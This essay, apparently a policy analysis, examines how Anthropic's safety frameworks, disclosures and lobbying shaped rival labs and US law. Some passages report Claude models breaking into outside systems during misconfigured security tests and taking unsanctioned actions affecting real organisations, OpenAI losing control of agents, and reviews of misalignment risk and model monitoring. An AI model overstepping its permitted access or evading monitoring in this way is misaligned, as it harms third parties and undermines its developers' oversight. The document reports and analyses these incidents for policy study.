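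For this to work, four things have to happen:

1. The company adopts a safety practice that outsiders can see.
2. Recruits, customers or journalists favour the company because of it.
3. Rivals expect to lose more by ignoring the practice than by copying it.
4. They copy the part that makes AI safer, and not just the name.

This process can fail at any of these steps. Outsiders can't see how well a lab guards its model weights, so they can't reward it for guarding them well. An engineer may admire one lab's caution and still join another for higher pay. Cost matters most at the third step. Suppose writing a safety policy takes $5 million of staff time. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a delay that cost a lab one quarter's growth of that size would be a thousand times as expensive as writing the policy. The race to the top should therefore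 spread cheap, visible practices much better than expensive or hidden ones.

Amodei's evidence comes from his own recruiting, and no rival has confirmed it. Published safety policies allow a better test because their dates and wording can be compared.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2. These models showed early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons, but weren't reliable enough to add much to what a search engine could provide.

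A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised to have world-class experts attack such a model, and not to release it if they found a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to pause training. It left the definition of level 4 for later.

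The idea came from a non-profit, ARC Evals, which is now METR. Anthropic's announcement gave it the credit, as did Amodei in a speech at the Bletchley summit that Anthropic published. A week after the announcement, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain:

- the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue;
- the protections those capabilities call for;
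- tests that give early warning;
- a plan to pause if protections fall behind;
- a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its word.

METR expected voluntary policies to be insufficient and didn't intend them to replace regulation. Anthropic was the first to turn the outline into rules that a working lab had to follow, and it wanted others to copy these rules. A later version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), says that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable".

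### Rivals, summits and laws

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets the company policies beside the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53. The wording below comes from the versions in force in December 2025, except for the Seoul commitments:

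| Text | First published | What triggers stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | September 2023 | "Capability Thresholds", each with "Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI's framework | December 2023 | "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework | May 2024 | "Critical Capability Levels" |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Thresholds for intolerable risk, which each company sets |
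| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities" |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" |

Some details match too. Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons covers helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covers helping anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". One company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have taken the phrase from the same experts.

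In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic reported that it had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That timing is accurate for OpenAI, which took three months, but Google DeepMind took eight.

OpenAI was also under pressure from governments. In July 2023 it had joined Anthropic, Google and others in making safety commitments to the White House, which Anthropic said overlapped significantly with its own level 2. The British government then asked the leading labs for their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it said it was "heartened" that Britain already advocated such policies. According to METR's 2023 page, a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary had also discussed responsible scaling. OpenAI would therefore probably have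 written some kind of policy anyway, though Anthropic's example may have led it to do so sooner and influenced the policy's form.

Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised governments they would publish such documents. The summit's deadline explains the timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

The Seoul commitments also did more to spread the frameworks than imitation did. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), three of the sixteen original signatories had published detailed policies beforehand. One was Anthropic, so at most two rivals had copied it by then. Nine more companies published frameworks by the end of 2025. But governments could ask for a framework more easily once three labs had published examples.

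The practice spread poorly outside the United States. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no policy, including France's Mistral and three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still found no published framework at Zhipu, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell its models in China and recruits few people who would otherwise work there, so the race to the top gives Chinese labs little reason to copy it.

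The last step, from company policies to law, is the hardest to credit to one company. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind such policies "helped to inform" the EU Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By 2025 the drafters had about a dozen policies to draw on, along with METR's comparisons of them. The AI Act already required providers to assess systemic risks, so the Code would have needed some procedure for this even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's example probably made these laws easier to write and more detailed, but it is much less likely that such laws depended on it to exist.

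### Whether the substance spread too

Companies have largely adopted the same format for their safety policies. By METR's count, all twelve published policies describe safeguards for releasing a model and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve policies on how much they commit each company to do, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The policies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. Nine scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and none promised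 to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure documents rather than conduct. A company can have better safeguards than it describes, or worse ones. The standard is also severe for a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The Future of Life Institute's grades, which a panel of seven experts gave in 2026, offer a partial check:

| Company | Risk governance, 2025 | Safeguards and monitoring, 2025 | Safety framework, 2026 |
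|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | B- |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | C |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D |

The first two columns come from Stelling and colleagues and the last from the Future of Life Institute. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so its grades aren't neutral, but both assessments rank Anthropic first and find large gaps between companies whose policies look alike. These gaps suggest that rivals copied the form of Anthropic's policies more readily than the substance.

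To meet its level 3 standard, which it first applied in May 2025, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that block dangerous biological content in users' requests and the model's answers. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers. These classifiers improve safety, and Anthropic considered the burden on its operations reasonable.

The more demanding part, a promise to stop, has fared worse. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. After Anthropic's change in February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" A leading company can lower standards in the same way it raises them. Anthropic widened its exception for competition in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs over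 the next six months. If timing is evidence that Anthropic spread the frameworks, it is also evidence that Anthropic spread the exception. But METR had recommended such an exception in 2023, provided that a company using it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

### What an outside review found

Anthropic now puts more weight on reporting its risks than on promising to stop. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models would act against the company, and Anthropic published a review by METR alongside it. Four months later, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial of outside risk assessment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. This is some of the better evidence for the race to the top, though METR organised the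 trial and may deserve as much credit as Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on misaligned models for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

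The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied on the internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR published it without redactions. Examples missing from the public version also led the reviewers to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than outsiders would have supposed. A rival that copied only the public report would have missed the more informative part of the practice.

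If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, that reassurance will no longer hold as they improve. The company with the highest grades doesn't yet have a method that its rivals could safely rely on.

### Publishing one's own accidents

On July 30, 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the incidents happened during security tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

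Anthropic found these incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and the company discovered a fourth incident only while gathering material that METR had requested. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

Separately, Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, independently of Anthropic, that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

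Labs have an incentive to publish safety policies, which earn praise, but not to disclose accidents, which bring bad headlines and give their opponents evidence. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own admissions that it lost control of agents. A lab that does disclose an accident is also tempted to play it down. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic described its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But Anthropic's September assessment judged that the models themselves had behaved badly.

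It is also unclear which company set the example, since OpenAI's accident came first and Anthropic may have searched its records because of it. A legal duty to report is likely to work better than example here, because it removes the advantage of keeping quiet.

### An officer whom rivals didn't appoint

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who, among other duties, approves decisions to train or release a model. Staff can anonymously report breaches of the scaling policy to the officer. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic a score of 75% for having an executive in charge of risk. Three other companies got 25% for something similar, and the remaining eight got zero. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind to appoint such an officer. Rivals haven't copied Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust either.

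An officer's salary is trivial for a frontier lab, so money doesn't explain this. The practice takes some power away from the chief executive, and few recruits or customers would notice if it were missing. Companies also prefer their own arrangements. OpenAI's strongest safeguard is its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has been no quicker to copy it than rivals have been to copy Anthropic's officer role, and scored 10% on that criterion compared with OpenAI's 90%.

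### Whether the leader's standard becomes the ceiling

If legislators turn a company's voluntary standard into law, they may require only what that company already does. They may also feel they have dealt with the problem.

A law that makes companies keep their own promises can discourage them from making strong ones. Suppose one lab promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "as appropriate". If both go six months without testing, only the first has clearly broken its promise, and California could seek up to $1 million from it.

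Calvin accuses Anthropic of responding to this incentive. Alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company wrote a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to meet its legal duties. He says this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use of the company's models. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. A company needs room to revise an experimental policy, but the public gains little from a law that enforces only the document with weaker commitments.

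People who favour starting from company policies reply that legislators need to see rules tried before they write their own. METR argued in 2023 that voluntary policies would give the world practice at writing rules based on tests of dangerous capabilities, and train people regulators could later hire.

A company's trial of an idea can also show that it works badly, as Anthropic's did. The EU Code requires risk tiers that are "measurable", but seven months after the Code came out, Anthropic reported that it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed the company's own thresholds. That supports testing rules on companies first, but only if legislators then use the results to revise the law.

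METR never wanted regulators simply to copy the companies, and expected outsiders to demand higher standards. Regulators could set those standards using the scores from Stelling and colleagues. A company that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had promised on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median and well above the top score, Anthropic's 34%. A law based on those practices would require more of every company, but nothing that no company had yet promised. However, for 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the best score, and it may never have had to keep its promise for a frontier model.

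## Lobbying and drafting legislation

Besides setting policies that legislators may copy, a company can lobby them, write text for their bills and pay for election campaigns, and Anthropic has done all three. Bills create a record of letters, amendments and votes, so outsiders can check this work more easily than Amodei's account of what recruits told his rivals.

### SB 1047

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The state could have sued a careless developer before anyone got hurt.

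In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, changed it. The company wanted the state to sue only over a catastrophe that had happened or was imminent, and it wanted courts to consider how good the developer's safety plan had been. It also opposed creating a new agency to oversee the rules. Wiener accepted several of these changes in August. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

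In a long post on December 7, 2026, Amodei described his part in the bill. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he wrote several alternative designs for the bill himself, discussed them with its sponsors and drafted most of the letter asking for amendments. He also called Governor Newsom. He had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral.

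That was a reasonable bet. If the original bill had a 5% chance of becoming law and the amended one a 30% chance, the amended bill was worth backing as long as it would do at least a sixth as much good. But the bet failed, and California got no law. The amendments are good evidence that Anthropic could change a bill's text, though they also weakened enforcement.

### The federal moratorium

The House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic wanted it removed: Amodei had opposed it in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

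It is hard to give Anthropic much credit for the result, because 48 senators could have switched their votes without changing it. The vote was closer than the final count, since Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been negotiating a shorter moratorium and gave up on it only the night before. But her stated concern was children and musicians, and the governors and child-safety groups had more influence with Republicans than an AI company did. Anthropic's opposition mainly made it harder to claim that the whole industry wanted the moratorium.

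Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that the order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants. Six months later, the administration had given no sign of doing either, and states had introduced more AI bills than the year before.

### SB 53, RAISE and Illinois

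After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Anthropic became the first major lab to endorse the bill on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

Anthropic's endorsement probably made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill, since he could point to a leading Californian company that accepted it. But the academics had supplied the design, and Wiener would have tried again anyway. Amodei says, in a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and was "not the limiting factor". An earlier version did require independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Wiener's staff could confirm or deny Amodei's account, which would be better evidence than his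 word.

Anthropic's part in New York's RAISE Act is less clear. In June 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, the company's co-founder Jack Clark publicly worried that it was too broad and that its fines could hurt small companies. A year later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. These can both be true, because the governor's amendments brought RAISE close to California's SB 53, which Anthropic already supported. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Anthropic therefore influenced New York's law mostly through California's.

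Illinois went further than California or New York. In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed a law modelled on theirs that also requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Amodei calls it the strongest law in the country and believes Anthropic played a key role in it, but the bill passed almost unanimously, so it may have passed without the company's help. He says Anthropic has also pushed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for bills stronger than California's SB 53.

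### What rivals wanted, and what they spent

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. The following year, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. Google asked the White House for a federal law that would override state laws. In spring 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, separate from the one Pritzker signed, that would have limited developers' liability for mass-casualty harms if they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill.

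OpenAI has since changed its public position. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that they named no role for government or means of enforcement.

The investors opposed to state regulation put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose main donors include the partners of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Meta set aside $65 million for state races. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On those figures, Anthropic's opponents had more than nine times as much money as it gave.

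Early results were mixed. In the March 2026 primaries, an affiliate of Public First spent more than $1 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won. In Illinois, Leading the Future backed Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because funds prefer to back candidates who are already likely to win. Spending can also influence legislators who fear becoming targets. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored RAISE, when he ran for Congress, and other legislators will have noticed.

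In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader promised to make AI a top priority. Parekh adds that candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Anthropic's $20 million can't explain a national swing. The larger sums on the other side didn't prevent it either, which suggests money matters less once voters care about an issue.

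### The leaked federal draft

In June 2026 US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft federal law that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

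Anthropic published its own Advanced AI Framework that June, proposing that regulators treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of the framework, says Congress shouldn't override state law unless the federal law is "at least as strong" as that proposal. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which was meant to turn the framework into legal text.

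#### When the government could block a model

Under the draft, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there.

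What qualifies depends mostly on how a court interprets "imminent". A 5% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people amounts to 50,000 deaths on average, a thousand times the threshold, but a court could decide that a 5% chance isn't imminent. The attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody, would probably not have qualified at any point.

The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim relays Calvin's objection that nothing required the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The harm to a developer could be large. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, ten days without any sales would cost it about $1.8 billion, more than the damage threshold for blocking a model.

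#### Who would check the models

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a lab could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. A report on the Hugging Face attack, filed at that deadline, could have come after the attack was over.

The draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A ban on paying evaluators according to their findings doesn't prevent this, because a lab can hire a different evaluator the next year.

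#### State law

The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. It left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Most of this resembles the FRONTIER Act. But Anthropic's text was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably have made a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

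The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act and with the principles that Amodei published six weeks later:

| | Leaked draft, October | FRONTIER Act, July | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Commerce must prove an imminent risk in court | Critics consider it easier than under the draft | Government can block release, internal use or training if the risk is unacceptable |
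| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Government agencies or bodies they license, plus evaluators inside each lab |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden; states also can't suspend a model | Overridden, without that extra limit | Mostly left in place; states can go further |
| Security and automated research | Stronger than FRONTIER, according to Hashim | Weaker | Adds a speed limit on self-improvement |

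Hashim also objects that the draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft also overrode state laws, only a new act of Congress could have made the rules stricter. This design is strange because the company itself complains about how slowly legislatures move.

### Anthropic's answer

An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within four days of the leak, the company had promised to rewrite part of the draft.

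Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the fullest reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was too loose, and said Anthropic wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the thresholds for harm came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He also said the draft preserved state liability law and left out the idea of slowing development because it was too new to put into legal language.

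Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that he hadn't read it. His account makes it less likely that he meant the draft to weaken the rules. But legislators still received a text in Anthropic's name that was weaker than the company's published framework, and the company corrected it only after someone leaked it. A congressional office that wanted a moderate bill could have treated the draft as the most that a safety-focused lab would ask for.

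#### Guarding against political abuse

Cimino defended the high bar for blocking models partly on principle, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard it against abuse. In his June essay, Amodei likewise asked for protection against political favouritism. An administration could threaten to block a company's model because its executives had criticised the president, or allow a worse model from a friendly company. Washington blocked two Claude models that month, which gave Anthropic a concrete reason to worry.

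A high bar for the safety power doesn't solve this problem if the government has other powers. Cimino said the draft left national security authorities and export controls intact. If so, a vindictive administration could use those instead, and the narrow clause would mainly restrain officials who were trying to follow the safety law. But Stanciuc said the draft barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model, so its effect would have depended on how courts reconciled that ban with the powers Cimino described.

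Mowshowitz proposes letting the government block a model first, then letting the company challenge the order quickly in court. That seems a better compromise. A wrongful block would cost the company some days of revenue until it won, whereas a court that took a month to stop an escaping model might act too late. Judges could also look for signs of favouritism, such as a similar model the government had left on sale.

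### The five principles

On November 30, Amodei set out what he thought a law on frontier AI should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes through them:

1. Companies assess the risks of each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions.
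3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth, Amodei earlier considered limiting the compute that labs use for capabilities research. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security, because this rewards a lab for making its models safer. However, such thresholds are hard to test, as Anthropic found with its own.

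These principles reverse the draft on the points that drew the most criticism. The government could act before a model existed, and without showing that a disaster was imminent. Parekh says the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. Amodei now wants a federal bill to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

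Before the essay appeared, David Karpf had objected to Amodei's comparison of outside monitoring of labs to bank supervision, because bank supervisors can impose serious penalties and METR can't. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest can't be aligned, so the industry can't restrain itself. The second principle addresses the objection about penalties, but only in outline, and the draft showed how much can change when Anthropic's staff turn an outline into clauses. Bullock thinks the company's actions should now count for more than its statements. Amodei has said he will lobby in person over the coming months, so there should soon be a bill to compare with the essay.

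Federal AI legislation may not become law soon, even if Anthropic lobbies hard for it. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so an override would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

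### Is it regulatory capture?

Amodei has acknowledged that his support for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture. Critics usually claim that Anthropic wants strict rules because small rivals can't afford them. After Amodei's December post, social media users accused him of trying to control who may develop AI, and in particular of targeting open-weight models that threaten Anthropic's business.

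Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of its revenue at the third quarter's rate, while a lab with revenue of $500 million would spend 4%. SB 53 and RAISE largely avoid this problem by applying their strictest duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The laws burden Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and publishing a transparency report will not put any of them out of business, so the charge is a weak explanation of the state laws.

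It has more force against the five principles, whose effects would differ:

| Provision | Small rivals | Open-weight developers | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Heavy cost unless exempt | Same as for closed models | Small cost |
| Evaluators inside the lab | Hard to host | Same as for closed models | Already has some |
| Waiting period before a model does research | Little effect until they reach the frontier | Little effect while they trail | Slows its main advantage |
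| Capability thresholds with matching security | Little effect until they reach the frontier | Could ban publishing the weights | Binds it first, as the leader |

A speed limit would set Anthropic back more than most rivals, because it has the leading models and uses them heavily to build the next ones. The limit would also give rivals time to catch up, so it would be an odd thing for a monopolist to want. The rule on matching security could help Anthropic, however. A developer can't protect weights that it has published, so the rule could end open-weight releases above the threshold, and some of Anthropic's cheapest competition with them. That would be regulatory capture only if the public would be better off with those releases. The Chinese open model that turned Firefox fixes into working attacks is some evidence that the public wouldn't be better off, at least above a certain level of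 danger.

The leaked draft fits a less common version of the regulatory capture charge, in which a company seeks weak rules to protect itself. Its high bar for blocking, lenient standards for evaluators and limits on the states would have helped every frontier lab, including Anthropic. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company focused on protecting itself after the government targeted it. Congress hasn't adopted any of it, so the draft hasn't led to regulatory capture. But it does show that Anthropic's private requests can be weaker than its public ones.

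More private documents would help decide the matter. Records of what Anthropic asked for in Illinois or Massachusetts could show whether it argued for stronger text in private, and legislative staff who dealt with several labs could say which labs resisted which clauses. It would also be informative if Anthropic supported an exemption for small developers, or accepted a strict rule that fell mostly on itself. If Anthropic opposed the speed limit once a bill contained one, that would be strong evidence against the company.

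### From American law to global rules

Anthropic has put most of its effort into American law. It aimed its June framework primarily at the federal government but wanted the principles to apply more widely, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei says his November principles are also primarily for the federal government, but that he means them for states and other countries as well.

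This is a sensible order of priorities for an American company. A federal law could require Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to test a model before training or internal use, and customers in other countries would benefit from those tests without any treaty. EU law also applies to these companies, but it is less certain to apply before a model is on sale, and the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. A federal law could also change what the United States seeks abroad. If it limited how fast American labs could develop AI, they would want the same limit on the Chinese lab Moonshot, much as DuPont wanted its European competitors regulated too.

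A weak federal law would have the opposite effect, because American negotiators would be unlikely to accept international rules stricter than their own. A law that allowed self-certified evaluators, for example, could limit the independent checks Britain can persuade the G20 to accept. The dispute in Washington over one clause may therefore affect other countries more than anything Anthropic tells them directly.

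The company's record outside the United States is thin by comparison. It took part in drafting the EU Code of Practice, along with nearly 1,000 other participants, and, ten days after OpenAI, said it would sign. It gives the UK's AI Security Institute access to its models, and in 2025 it signed an agreement with the British government on using AI in public services. Clark spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, three years before Amodei addressed the Council himself. This work gives Anthropic access to policymakers, and some of it is useful to the governments concerned. But no clause in a European law, British policy or UN resolution is publicly traceable to Anthropic the way the amendments to SB 1047 are.

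## One company slowing down, and its dependence on its own government

A lab can slow down before any law requires it to. In autumn 2026 Anthropic began to do so on a small scale, while asking governments to hold every lab to a similar pace. How much this achieves depends on how rivals react and how much freedom the US government allows the company.

### What restraint can change in a rival's reasoning

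A lab's restraint is unconditional if it stops or slows down regardless of what others do. Its rivals then face less competition. A rival that was cutting corners only to keep up can be more careful, but one that mainly wants to win can now win more easily.

Conditional restraint is a promise to slow down if others do. It gives rivals a reason to slow down, because their competitor will do the same, but only if each side can check what the other is doing.

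A lab can also make a small sacrifice to show good faith. This barely changes the race, but it can change what rivals expect the lab to do, and in a stag hunt each side acts on what it expects the other to do. In the earlier example with a damage of 4, a player should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic would keep to a joint slowdown. It expects a sincere Anthropic to announce a delay 80% of the time, and an insincere one to do so 40% of the time, for the publicity. An announcement then raises the rival's confidence to 67%, which is enough for it to join the slowdown. If an insincere Anthropic would announce a delay 70% of the time, the rival's confidence rises only to 53%, and it does not join.

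### The three-step plan

In his September essay, Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing AI development without stopping it, and proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
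3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The other two depend on other companies and governments. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. By that definition, a lab that postpones a training run but reaches the same capability on almost the same day has done very little pacing.

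Others in the industry had already raised the idea of slowing down. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had paused some of its training by then. Anthropic did the same for several weeks after its own models' break-ins (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both companies were reacting to accidents, so these pauses are weak evidence that either would slow down without one.

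In an open letter, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that labs had to coordinate to survive it.

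### Evaluators inside the lab

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators embedded in a lab can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. It would be hard to verify that a lab is pacing its development without them. For example, if a lab promises to keep a new model away from its researchers for two weeks, someone has to be able to check the records of who used it.

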